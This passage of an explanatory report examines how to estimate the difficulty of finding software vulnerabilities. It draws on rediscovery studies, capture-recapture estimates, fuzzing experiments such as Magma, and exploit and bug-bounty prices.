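Herr and colleagues also recorded how many vulnerabilities had more than one duplicate. If every Chrome bug were equally likely to attract further reports, an overall rediscovery rate of 10.8% would mean that about 6% of the rediscovered bugs had two or more duplicates. The actual share was about 20%. In Firefox it was about 30%, compared with an expected 7%, and in Android about 30%, compared with an expected 12%. Some bugs therefore seem to be much easier to find than others, as Herr and colleagues suspected. This is not proof, because bugs that go unpatched for longer have more time to collect duplicates, and news of one bug can lead many people to search the same code.

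### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the rediscovery rate is calculated. Herr and colleagues compared their estimate of 10.8% to 21.9% with RAND's 5.7% and called the gap striking. But calculating the rate from the vulnerabilities' life expectancy in the same RAND records gives about 13.5% a year, which is within the range Herr and colleagues reported.

The gap over shorter periods is harder to explain. At RAND's average rate, outsiders would disclose about 3.5% of BUSBY's vulnerabilities within 90 days, or about 6% at the faster first-year rate. Herr and colleagues found that 9.5% of Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of Android vulnerabilities had duplicates after three months.

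One likely reason is that the two studies sampled different kinds of bugs. BUSBY kept vulnerabilities it could turn into working attacks, and about 60% of them were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The Harvard vulnerabilities were all in open-source projects, and some may have been impossible to exploit.

The searchers also differed. BUSBY's were skilled specialists working in secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such specialists look for different flaws and use different techniques from people who report what they find. They advise exploit developers to read the most complex parts of a program to stay ahead of fuzzers and bounty hunters. The people in the Harvard data came from one large community and often used the same tools, so two of them should find the same bug more often than one of them and BUSBY would.

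Reporting incentives also affected which collisions each team could detect. Ablon and Bogart already had BUSBY's private finds, so they needed only one public report to identify a collision. The Harvard team needed two reports of the same bug, but a bug bounty normally goes only to the first person to report it. Once a fix is public, hardly anyone reports the bug again. Someone connected with OpenSSL told the team that an open-source project might publish a fix within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. Even when a second report arrives, the project may not record it. OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta for Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery is missing from the data.

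The Harvard figures count duplicates only until a fix comes out, so they are not really yearly rates, although Herr and colleagues describe them that way. Suppose a project fixes every bug after 90 days, and 10% of its bugs have duplicates by then. If reports had continued at the same pace, about a third would have had duplicates after a full year. The pace may well slow, since about two-thirds of the duplicates in both Chrome and Android arrived within the first month. But the fixes could also have caused that slowdown, and the two effects can't be separated using the records.

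Herr and colleagues criticised the RAND study for its small sample, about nine usable exploits a year, and for keeping the data secret, so that nobody can replicate the results. Governments want to know how often a rival's secret finds match their own, but the study uses public finds as a stand-in for the rival's, which Ablon and Bogart themselves call a weak assumption. Two secret teams might find the same bugs more often because they want similar bugs and use similar methods, or less often because each stops searching a product once it has a few exploits for it.

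The Harvard study also drew criticism, partly because the Android records came from an internal Google system that outsiders can't check. More seriously, many of the duplicates may not be independent, a problem Herr and colleagues admit they could not solve. Several of the Android duplicates involved Stagefright, a media library that became notorious in 2015 and attracted many researchers. Similarly, exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a hint about where someone had found a bug could be enough for others to find it. In such cases, a collision reflects shared information as much as how easy the bug was to find.

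The two studies suggest that other searchers rediscover roughly one in ten to one in five serious vulnerabilities in popular software a year. This estimate could be far off in either direction. The true rate is higher because some finds are kept secret and some duplicates are missing from the data, but the rate of independent rediscovery is lower because some searchers share tips.

### Hard to find, or too many to collide

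A low collision rate may mean that each bug is so hard to find that few people succeed. It may also mean that there are so many bugs that two searchers rarely find the same one, even if each bug is easy to recognise once someone looks at the right piece of code. Ablon and Bogart mention both explanations and note that they could be true at once.

Two programs can have the same collision rate even if bugs are much harder to find in one than in the other. For example, two equally good teams might search a program with 10,000 easy-to-spot bugs, where each team has time to deal with only 100. The second team then has a 1% chance of finding any particular bug, so it will rediscover about one of the first team's 100 finds. Another program might have only 100 bugs, each so obscure that a team has a 1% chance of finding it. The collision rate is again 1%, but each team can expect to find just one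 bug.

The collision rate therefore measures how hard it is to find a particular bug. Judging how hard it is to find any bug at all also requires knowing how many bugs each searcher found and how long it took. BUSBY's records did not include search times, but one exploit development company told Ablon and Bogart that it took about a month on average to find a vulnerability, and another said two to three weeks. So a skilled team may find a usable vulnerability in about a month, even though it takes around seven years for someone else to find and publish the same one.

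A high collision rate usually suggests that bugs are easy to find, but Ablon and Bogart point out that a hard-to-find bug can also produce many collisions if researchers all use the same technique. A new tool can make a previously difficult bug easy for everyone to find at about the same time.

### Estimating how many bugs there are

If we know how many bugs each searcher found and how many they both found, we can estimate the total number of bugs. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. For software, the first searcher's bugs correspond to the marked fish, and the second searcher's bugs correspond to the second batch.

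Suppose a program contains N bugs. The first searcher finds n₁ of them, the second finds n₂, and m bugs appear on both lists. If the second searcher is no more and no less likely to find a bug that the first one found, then the second searcher's share of the first list should be about the same as the share of all bugs:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 100 bugs on the first list, 80 on the second and 8 on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 8, or 1,000 bugs. The two searchers have found 172 different bugs, so about 828 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight shared bugs. Five shared bugs would have given an estimate of 1,600, and eleven about 730. The formula gives no estimate if the lists share no bugs.

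This result also gives a discovery rate. The second searcher found 80 of an estimated 1,000 bugs, so the chance of finding any given bug was 8%. If the search took 400 hours, the searcher found a bug every five hours, but the average rate for a particular bug was about one per 4,800 hours. This is the only method discussed so far that separates the number of bugs from how hard each one is to find. However, it requires several assumptions that usually don't hold for software.

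The estimate is too low when the searchers share methods. For example, both might use the same fuzzer or AI model, which can find only 200 of the 1,000 bugs. If they find 100 and 80 of these, about 40 will be on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 200. That is a fair estimate of the bugs this tool can find, but it leaves out the other 800.

Unequal difficulty has the same effect, even if the searchers work in completely different ways. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 bugs are easy and each searcher finds half of them, while the other 900 are hard and each searcher finds 5%. Each will find about 95 bugs, of which 50 are easy and 45 are hard. They will share about 25 of the easy bugs but only two of the hard ones, so the formula gives about 330 bugs in total. This estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of easy bugs, while most of the 1,000 bugs are hard. The multiple duplicates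 in Chrome, Firefox and Android suggest that this bias is substantial in real software.

If the searchers concentrate on different parts of the code, the estimate is too high. Suppose half of the 1,000 bugs are in a browser's graphics code and half in its network code. The first searcher finds 90 bugs in the graphics code and 10 in the network code, and the second finds 8 and 72. On average, they would have only about three bugs in common, and the formula would give a total of about 2,800. A private team that avoids the places where bounty hunters look would cause the same error.

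Unreported finds and quick fixes also inflate the estimated total. If the second searcher found eight of the first searcher's bugs but reported only four because the others were already public, the second list would shrink from 80 bugs to 76, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,900. Applying the formula to the public Harvard data on duplicates is therefore risky.

Spring goes further and argues that capture-recapture doesn't work for fuzzing at all. His first objection is that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Testing whether a single fix removes both requires deciding what counts as a single fix. His second objection is that the method requires the two searches to be statistically independent, and the outputs of a program under test are not.

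Both objections are sound, and to some extent they apply to human searchers too. One BUSBY analyst wrote three exploits that turned out to use the same vulnerability, and the group realised this only when someone else published an advisory. If specialists can miss a match among their own finds, they will certainly miss some between two strangers' reports. Still, maintainers who have to write the fix are better placed to match human reports than a program is to match thousands of crashes.

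The method can still be useful despite Spring's point about independence, as long as the direction of the error is known. If two teams search the whole program, report everything and compare their lists before anyone fixes a bug, the main remaining biases come from the teams sharing methods and from some bugs being harder to find than others. Both make the estimate too low, so it can serve as a rough minimum for the number of bugs. It would also make the average bug look easier to find than it is, because it would leave out many of the hardest ones.

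## How long would automated testing take to find the bug?

Bug lifetimes and collision rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much effort went into the search. A fuzzer's effort is easy to record because it runs a known number of inputs, and researchers can repeat the search from the start as often as their computing time allows. Even after a bug is fixed, they can fuzz the old version of the program and measure how long the bug takes to find. But the result applies only to one fuzzer with one setup, and a different setup can take weeks to find a bug that the first found in minutes.

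### Reaching, triggering and detecting a bug

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they keep track of which code each input runs. AFL and LibFuzzer, two of the most popular, work roughly like this:

1. A developer builds the program with extra instructions that record which branches each run takes. A branch is a point where the program can continue in more than one way. The developer usually adds a sanitizer too.
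2. The fuzzer loads some starting inputs, called seeds, such as a folder of small, valid images.
3. It picks a seed and changes it at random places, for example by overwriting a few bytes.
4. It runs the program on the changed input and saves that input if the program crashes or the sanitizer reports an error.
5. If the input took a new branch, or took a known branch much more often than before, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. It then picks another seed and starts again.

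Random bytes almost never form a valid image, so a program that reads images would reject them at once. A slightly altered image may get past the first few checks, and the fuzzer can then alter that image further to get past the next few. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Cadar describe this as gradually reaching deeper into the code.

Three things must happen before a fuzzer reports a bug. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, a set of test programs for comparing fuzzers, call them reaching, triggering and detecting. An input reaches a bug when it makes the program run the faulty line, and triggers it when it also meets the condition that makes the line fail. The fuzzer detects the bug if it notices the failure. The discovery rate per input is therefore a product:

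r = P(reach) × P(trigger, once reached) × P(detect, once triggered)

If one input in 100 reaches the bug, one in a million of those triggers it, and the sanitizer catches every failure, then r is 1 in 100 million. At 10,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would take just under three hours on average to find the bug.

The time automated testing takes to find a bug depends only partly on the bug itself. If the harness never calls the faulty function, the fuzzer can't reach the bug. Hazimeh and his co-authors tested one bug in the image library libtiff with two harnesses, an ordinary command-line program and one written for fuzzing. Inputs reached the faulty line quickly with both, but all seven fuzzers in the study triggered the bug sooner with the harness written for fuzzing.

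Seeds can matter as much. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that many OSS-Fuzz projects supplied seeds that already covered so much that the fuzzer soon stopped discovering anything new. They had to remove the seeds to measure any progress.

Measuring time to discovery after a bug is known can make the bug look easier to find than it was. Someone who knows where the bug is can choose a harness and seeds that lead straight to it, but the people who fuzzed the program earlier had to guess which ones to use.

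### A bug behind one exact value

Suppose a program crashes only if four particular bytes of the input hold one exact value. Four bytes contain 32 bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If a fuzzer fills in these bytes at random and runs 10,000 inputs a second, it will take about 430,000 seconds, or five days, on average. If the value has 64 bits, the average wait is about 58 million years.

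Now suppose the program checks the value one byte at a time. When the first byte is right, the program takes a new branch, which the fuzzer detects, so it saves that input and works on the second byte. Each byte takes 256 attempts on average, so the fuzzer needs about 1,000 inputs for the 32-bit value and about 2,000 for the 64-bit value. Both take a fraction of a second.

This assumes that the fuzzer changes only the right bytes. If it instead changes one random byte of a 1,000-byte file each time, always starting from its best input so far, it needs about a million inputs to find the 32-bit value, which still takes less than two minutes. Finding the same bug can therefore take two minutes or five days, depending on whether the fuzzer can detect partial matches. A person who reads the source code and sees the value written there needs only one input.

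Hazimeh and colleagues found a similar contrast in the image library libpng. One bug occurs only if the image file contains an optional section with a certain four-letter name. The fuzzer honggfuzz monitors the functions that compare strings, so it can match the name piece by piece, and it triggered the bug in 57 seconds on average. SymCC-AFL, which uses symbolic execution to treat the program's checks as equations and solve them for a suitable input, took 23 minutes. AFL and four other fuzzers based on it never triggered the bug in ten 24-hour runs each.

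Another libpng bug is triggered only when the image width is one exact 32-bit number. That number doesn't appear in the code, which contains only a calculation that comes out as zero when the width has that value. With no stored value to match, honggfuzz lost most of its advantage and took 17.7 hours on average, counting each failed run as only 24 hours. AFL++, AFLFast and FairFuzz never triggered the bug within a day. Hazimeh and colleagues point out that the width is easy to find by setting the calculation equal to zero and solving.

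### Timing runs that find nothing

Fuzzers make random choices, so the time to discovery can vary widely between runs with the same setup. Many runs also end before the fuzzer finds the bug. This is the same censoring problem Ablon and Bogart faced with exploits that were still secret when their study ended.

Suppose a researcher runs a fuzzer ten times for up to 24 hours each. Two runs find the bug, after 6 and 18 hours, and the other eight find nothing. Averaging the two successes gives 12 hours, and counting each failure as 24 hours gives 21.6 hours. Both figures are too low because the failed runs would have needed more than 24 hours. If the discovery rate is constant, the researcher can use Ablon and Bogart's method and divide the total running time, 216 hours, by the number of finds. This gives 108 hours, though an estimate based on only two finds could be far off.

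Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma by reinserting 118 real, previously fixed bugs into recent versions of seven open-source programs. They added a check at each bug to record when an input reached or triggered it. They then ran seven fuzzers on each program, ten times for 24 hours and ten times for a week, using 200,000 processor hours in total.

They used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how likely each bug was to remain untriggered over time. When every run has the same time limit, this method gives the same average time as counting each failed run at the full limit, so the averages depend on the limit. For the libpng bug that needs an exact width, SymCC-AFL's average was 14.6 hours with the 24-hour limit and 76.8 hours with the one-week limit.

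Together, the fuzzers triggered 43 bugs within 24 hours, but no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. All seven consistently found 17 of the bugs. Another 19 took more than 20 hours on average across the fuzzers, so most runs probably failed to trigger them. Which bugs were hard also varied widely from fuzzer to fuzzer. The table gives average times to trigger five of the bugs, with failed runs counted as 24 hours; "none" means all ten runs failed.

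| Program with the bug | AFL | AFLFast | AFL++ | FairFuzz | MOPT-AFL | honggfuzz | SymCC-AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 1.1 min | 1.5 min | 1.4 min | 12.1 h | 1.4 h | 9.7 h | none |
| libpng (four-letter name) | none | none | none | none | none | 57 s | 23 min |
| Poppler (PDF library) | none | none | none | none | 14 min | none | none |
| libtiff | none | none | 13.9 h | none | none | 4.1 h | none |
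| OpenSSL | 21.3 h | 23.3 h | none | 22.0 h | 22.6 h | 21.0 h | 10.1 h |

The Poppler bug is the most extreme case. MOPT-AFL found it in about 15 minutes, while honggfuzz did not find it in ten week-long runs. Honggfuzz was still one of the two best fuzzers in the 24-hour runs. MOPT-AFL overtook it in the week-long runs by triggering 11 more bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz found.

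One fuzzer might miss a bug that another finds in minutes. Because a searcher can use any fuzzer, the shortest time among several very different ones would be a better measure of difficulty than a single fuzzer's time. Honggfuzz ran at least three times as many inputs per second as the AFL-based fuzzers, so comparing fuzzers by hours partly measures their speed. Comparing them by number of inputs would avoid this.

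### What an unsuccessful search rules out

A bug that has survived E hours of search probably has a discovery rate below 3/E per hour. The same limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies to inputs. If a fuzzer has run n independent inputs without triggering the bug, we can be 95% confident that the chance of an input triggering it is no higher than about 3/n.

If a fuzzer misses a bug in ten 24-hour runs, its average rate of finding that bug is probably no higher than 3 per 240 hours. A fuzzer marked "none" in the table would therefore probably need at least 80 hours on average to find the bug. For honggfuzz and the Poppler bug, ten weeks of failed runs raise this minimum to 560 hours.

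The rule gives less protection against attackers than it may seem to. Suppose an OSS-Fuzz project runs its daily share of inputs, 200 billion, and none triggers a certain bug. The rule then limits the chance per input to about 1 in 67 billion. But if the true chance is at that limit, an attacker who runs another 200 billion inputs with the same setup has a 95% chance of finding the bug. To be confident that this attacker has less than a 1% chance, the project would have to run 300 times as many inputs as the attacker, with none triggering the bug.

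The rule also assumes that the chance per input stays the same, which isn't true of coverage-guided fuzzers. Suppose a fuzzer runs a billion inputs without triggering the bug behind the 32-bit value. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 330 million for the chance per input. But if the fuzzer has just matched the third of the four bytes and changes only the fourth, its next input has a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the bug. The rule is more reliable when a fuzzer has made no progress for a long time, because the chance per input is then less likely to be changing.

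### The chance of seeing something new

The rule of three uses only the fact that a fuzzer has not found the bug. Böhme also wanted to use everything else that fuzzing reveals about the program, so he borrowed methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to discover. He treats each input as a caught animal, whose species is whatever the input makes the program do, such as follow a particular path through its code.

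The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If a fuzzer has run n inputs and seen f₁ behaviours exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about f₁/n. This is because if we set aside one of the n inputs at random, its behaviour is missing from the rest only if the fuzzer saw that behaviour once. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so the probability is f₁/n, and the next input should have almost the same chance of showing a new behaviour.

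Suppose a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and found 2,000 paths, 50 of which were taken by only one input. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in 10 million, or 1 in 200,000. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, also uses this figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes an error. If no input has caused an error so far, the first one that does will count as a new behaviour, so an error can't be more likely than a new behaviour.

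In the example, this limit is loose because most new paths are harmless. The rule of three gives a much lower limit of about 1 in 3.3 million for the same run. But the Good-Turing approach can also help decide whether to keep fuzzing. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If the fuzzer has seen 25 paths exactly twice, about 50 paths remain unseen. Böhme's formulas then predict that another 10 million inputs would find about 32 of them, after which the chance that an input finds a new path would be about 1 in 540,000.

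Böhme describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer can be part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers decided mostly from experience.

Some computer scientists doubt that testing some inputs can support conclusions about untested ones. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a few points on a bridge because a bridge behaves much the same under similar loads, whereas software can work for one input and fail for a similar one. Böhme replies that the statistical methods don't need similar inputs to behave alike. He admits it is easy to write a program with an extremely rare failure, but says typical programs are not like that.

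Böhme estimates the chance that more of the same testing will reveal something, which makes sense even if software doesn't behave smoothly. But this chance can be tiny even when a serious bug exists. For example, a fuzzer that can't make partial matches will almost certainly never find a bug behind a check for a specific 64-bit value, though someone reading the code might find it in minutes.

Coverage-guided fuzzers also bias the estimate. When one finds a rare behaviour, it saves the input and makes many variations of it, so it soon triggers the same behaviour again. This reduces f₁ even if much remains undiscovered, and can make the remaining risk look too low. The bias was fairly small in Böhme's tests on six programs, but it may not be small for a program with one rare and important check.

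Researchers are still working on these predictions. Böhme and co-authors later published papers on the remaining risk in coverage-guided fuzzing, on estimating when coverage will level off, and on extrapolating how fast it grows. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examines a million fuzzing sessions, and *Raise or Check?* (2026) is about predicting whether a continuously fuzzed project needs more fuzzing.

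### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk studied how many more bugs a fuzzer finds when it has more computing power. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four processor years. They ran LibFuzzer four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, for six hours each time. They also ran LibFuzzer 20 times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and AFL ten times on each of six larger projects.

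The study divided its recorded times by the number of machines instead of running thousands of them, so six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and with no overhead, so real fleets would do worse.

More machines found the same bugs proportionally faster. LibFuzzer on one machine took five hours and 55 minutes to find crashes in 166 fuzzing campaigns, and 512 simulated machines would have taken less than a minute. But finding additional bugs required exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to this pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities found.

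In Anderson's formula, the rate at which testing finds new bugs is K/t, where K is a constant and t is the total testing time. The rate halves whenever the testing time doubles, so each doubling yields the same number of bugs. Anderson derived this pattern from theory, and Böhme and Falk observed it in real fuzzing.

Their explanation is that a few bugs are easy to trigger and many are extremely rare. Suppose the easiest bug has a chance of 1 in a million per input, the next 1 in 2 million, the next 1 in 4 million, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, roughly one more bug becomes likely to be found.

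In one of Böhme and Falk's simulations, bugs kept turning up at a steady pace as the search effort increased 256-fold. If all bugs were equally hard to find, the share found would have risen from 10% to 90% over about a 22-fold increase, leaving few to find after that. The steady pace supports the survivorship argument's assumption that some bugs are much harder to find than others, which Alexopoulos and colleagues doubted. The support is only partial because the 25 vulnerabilities came from different programs. Some programs may be harder to fuzz, and bugs within each one could still be about equally hard to find.

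Böhme and Falk use an imaginary case to show how much extra computing power it takes to find more bugs. Google has stopped finding bugs with its usual machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker would then need 100 times as many machines as Google's enlarged fleet to find five more in a month. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with only twice that fleet would have about a 15% chance or less of finding a bug. This looks too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs works out to about 0.75 per doubling, which would give the attacker roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

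The exponential growth in testing effort applies only as long as the fuzzer stays the same. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the specialists who commented on the results, pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed and better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort by orders of magnitude. Even with the same fuzzer, coverage can unexpectedly start to grow faster, as it did when AFL fuzzed the library libxml2. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady growth per doubling, so a forecast based only on the first phase would have been wrong.

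### Code that ran without failing

Developers often judge fuzzing by its coverage, the share of the code that the inputs have run, but an input can run a faulty line without triggering the bug. Suppose a line fails for only one of 4.3 billion possible values. A coverage report will mark the line as covered after one input runs it, but if 10 million inputs run it with random values, the chance that any of them triggers the bug is only about 0.2%.

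Magma has real examples of this. Inputs from every fuzzer reached the OpenSSL bug in the table within 15 seconds, but the fuzzers took more than 20 hours on average to trigger it. For one libtiff bug, they reached the faulty line in less than two hours on average, but none triggered the bug in ten week-long runs. The original bug report included an input that triggered it, so triggering it was possible.

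In total, the fuzzers reached 74 of the 118 bugs within 24 hours and triggered 43. Some of the 31 that they reached but did not trigger may have become impossible to trigger because the surrounding code later changed. Hazimeh and colleagues had inputs that triggered only 54 of the 118 bugs.

If an AI model finds a bug in a line that fuzzers have run millions of times, those runs are weak evidence that the bug was hard to find. It would help to know how many different values the fuzzers tried at that line and how close those values came to triggering the bug.

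A fuzzer can also trigger a bug without detecting it. One libpng bug makes the library give two different sizes for an image's colour table. The fuzzers triggered it in about 24 seconds on average, but Magma recorded this only because it includes a check for that bug. In normal use, the bug causes no crash and no standard sanitizer would detect it, so a fuzzer could trigger it repeatedly without reporting it.

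Many flaws in a program's logic, including some very serious ones, also don't cause a crash. A program may run normally while giving an ordinary user an administrator's powers, or while passing text from a stranger to the operating system as a command. A fuzzer can detect such a flaw only if someone has specified what the program should do, or if it can compare the program with another that does the same job. Bugs that use up memory or processor time are easier to detect, but often only long after the input that caused them, when the program runs out of memory or exceeds a time limit.

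If the bug is a race condition, the same input may trigger it on one run and not on the next. When an input triggers the bug only once in ten runs, the fuzzer will usually miss the bug when it tries that input and may discard the input.

Böhme therefore limits his statistical guarantees to the kinds of vulnerability that the checking tools can recognise. For other kinds, the detection term in the formula for r is zero, so the expected time to discovery is infinite, however simple the mistake. Years of fuzzing without a report are no evidence that such a flaw is hard to find, because a person or an AI model that understands what the program should do might notice it on a first reading.

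## What do exploit and bounty prices say about difficulty?

Fuzzing times apply only to bugs that a fuzzer can detect. Money could measure the search for any kind of bug by any kind of searcher, because processor time, expert labour and AI model runs all have a cost. But exploit and bounty prices cover much more than the search, because brokers buy finished attacks and software makers pay for reports according to how much damage a bug could do. If people instead traded newly found bugs in an open market, the price might show roughly how much searching it takes to find one.

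### Using a reward to measure security

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. The idea came from cryptography, where analysts estimate what an adversary would have to spend to break a cipher using the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. RSA, an encryption company, had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its system's keys. As long as nobody claimed the money, customers had some reason to think breaking a key would cost more than the reward.

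Schechter wanted to do the same for ordinary software. A company would offer a fixed reward for every new vulnerability in its product and repair each one until the reports stopped. The reward would then be a lower limit on the cost to break the product, because anyone who expected to find another vulnerability for less would have a reason to try. The company could also buy a working exploit for a rival's product. The price would be an upper limit on the cost to break that product, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit for the same amount.

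A bug's price is a reasonable upper limit on what an attacker would need to pay, but it is a poor guide to how hard the bug was to find. Searchers have already spent the money on finding a bug by the time they can sell it, so they may accept any price that beats their other offers. Someone who spent $50,000 on a search might sell the result for $10,000, and someone else might get $10,000 for a bug they came across in an afternoon. A steady supply of bugs at one price is better evidence of difficulty, because few people will keep searching at a loss.

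The lower limit holds only if people searched. An unclaimed reward may mean that the remaining bugs are hard to find or that nobody looked for them, and a bug's age is ambiguous in the same way. A large reward makes it more likely that someone looked.

Cost to break also describes only the cheapest bug for the most efficient searcher. A program with one easy bug and a thousand hard ones has a low cost to break until someone fixes the easy one. The measure also includes the cost of building an exploit. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, including Schechter, 2005) leaves this out and uses the expected cost of finding a vulnerability, which follows directly from the discovery rate. If a searcher finds bugs at a rate of r per hour and each hour costs w dollars, the expected cost of finding one is w/r. At $100 an hour and one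 bug every 500 hours, that is $50,000.

### Bug auctions

A fixed reward may be much higher than necessary, so Schechter also suggested starting low and raising the reward until someone reports a bug. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is an auction with many sellers and one buyer. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour (he writes "a day", but his calculation uses an hour), reaching $436 after 14 days without a report. The buyer pays only the first person to report a bug, and the reward then drops back to $100.

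Suppose finding a bug would cost one tester $300 and another $400. The first would like to wait until the reward reaches $600, but the second may claim it as soon as it passes $400. Competition therefore keeps the payment between the lowest cost and the second lowest, and the company learns roughly what the search cost.

This works only if testers worry that someone else will report their bug first. Ozment recognised that if no bug is easier to find than any other, a tester who has found one can delay reporting it with little fear that someone else will find it too. Even at the rediscovery rates in the RAND and Harvard studies, a tester who waits a month has only a 1% to 2% chance of losing the bug, so waiting is profitable if the reward grows faster than that. A report of any other bug would reset the reward, but a patient tester could wait for it to climb again. The company would then pay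 more than it cost to find the bug.

Ozment also describes several ways to cheat. An engineer could plant bugs and share the rewards with an outside tester. A company could have someone report a bug it already knew about to bring down a reward that had grown too large. A tester could collect the reward and then sell the bug to criminals before the company released a fix, earning more in total than either price shows. Even without cheating, Ozment says, an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break because it also reflects the tester's risk and the cost of making a report.

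Rainer Böhme (not the Böhme who studied fuzzing) compared four types of market in *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2006): public challenges with rewards, brokers, insurance against attacks, and exploit derivatives. Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain security event happens. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) quotes his conclusion that derivatives and insurance were both acceptable, and that derivatives had the advantage of reacting quickly.

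The price of an exploit derivative would still depend on search effort as well as difficulty. Suppose a contract pays $100 if anyone reports a serious bug in a certain program this year, and it trades at $30. Traders apparently think there is about a 30% chance of a report. If the program has one such bug, that chance is 1 − exp(−rE), where r is the discovery rate and E is the search effort, so rE is about 0.36. Like survival, the price gives only this product, and traders would pay more for the contract if they heard that more people were searching.

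### Secret sales and missing prices

The price of a bug tends to track the cost of finding it when many buyers compete, sellers know what similar bugs have sold for, and anyone with the skill can start or stop searching. If bugs cost $20,000 to find and sold for $100,000, more people would search for them and undercut each other. If they sold for $10,000, people would do other work until buyers raised their offers.

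The trade in zero-days met none of these conditions when Miller (2007), in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, described his attempts to sell two exploits. Sellers had no central place to find buyers and had to call companies they thought might be interested. Each call was risky because even a vague description could reveal the bug. If a seller mentions that a flaw affects every version after 3.21a, for example, the buyer can look at what changed in that version and may find the flaw without paying. The buyer, in turn, can't be sure that the seller won't sell the same bug to someone else.

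Sellers were also in a hurry because a bug could suddenly become worthless if someone else published it. Yet SNOSoft, a broker for the more expensive exploits, usually took one or two months to complete a sale, and sometimes more than four. Programmes that bought bugs openly were faster and safer, but Miller says they paid far less than a researcher might get elsewhere.

Miller collected what estimates he could and concluded that a fair price for a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer might be anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. That range is too wide to separate a bug that takes a week to find from one that takes a year. In his talk *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme called the market neither structured nor liquid. Shostack + Friends' *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) adds that legal threats probably distorted prices too much for them to be useful as data.

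A flaw in how Windows displayed certain image files shows how a single price can mislead. An unnamed person found it around 1 December 2005, and developing an exploit took a few days. By the middle of the month, two or three Russian groups were selling the exploit for $4,000, according to a Kaspersky researcher quoted in Financial Cryptography. That was the price of one copy, and nobody knows how many copies the groups sold. Ten sales would have brought in $40,000.

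Criminals can also rent out an exploit as a service. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), which covers Allodi's research on an underground market, reports that such services may greatly reduce the cost of developing exploits. Allodi found that exploit prices in the underground market matched or exceeded those in legitimate markets. This may help explain where people choose to sell, but prices for shared access are no better a measure of search effort.

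### What exploit brokers buy

Brokers pay the most for exclusive, reliable attacks on popular products. Pesoli and colleagues list other features that raise the price, such as working remotely without any action by the victim, surviving a restart, and being hard to detect. The attack may also need to escape the sandbox, a restricted environment that browsers and phones use to limit the damage from a bug. Doing all this often requires chaining several vulnerabilities.

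The table combines the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, an exploit broker, with prices that Miller gathered. Pesoli and colleagues took the Crowdfense list from the news site TechCrunch.

| Year | Product or buyer | Type of price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Netscape browser | Bounty | $1,000 |
| 2005 | Microsoft Excel vulnerability on eBay | Highest bid before the auction came down | About $1,200 |
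| 2005 | Windows image file exploit | Asking price per copy | $4,000 |
| By 2007 | Mozilla | Bounty | $500 |
| By 2007 | Zero Day Initiative and iDefense, which bought bugs openly | Estimate of usual payments | $2,000–$10,000 |
| By 2007 | Internet Explorer exploit | Estimate | $60,000–$120,000 |
| By 2007 | "Some exploits" | A government official's estimate | $200,000–$250,000 |
| 2024 | Chrome | Crowdfense's advertised price | Up to $3 million |
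| 2024 | Safari | Crowdfense's advertised price | Up to $3.5 million |
| 2024 | WhatsApp or iMessage | Crowdfense's advertised price | $3–$5 million |
| 2024 | Android | Crowdfense's advertised price | Up to $5 million |
| 2024 | iPhone | Crowdfense's advertised price | $5–$7 million |

An advertised price is an offer for an attack that meets all the broker's requirements, and few submissions may meet them. SNOSoft received about five submissions a day and completed one or two sales a month, so it sold about 1% of what researchers sent. A broker may benefit from advertising a high price even if it seldom pays it, because the price attracts sellers.

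Crowdfense's top price for a Chrome attack was 25 to 50 times the 2007 estimate for Internet Explorer, not adjusted for inflation. People in the industry told TechCrunch that prices had risen because exploitation had become more complex and took longer. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't show how much harder each bug became to find. If an attack once needed one bug and now needs three, plus months of work to make them function together, its price can rise a great deal even if each bug is as easy to find as before.

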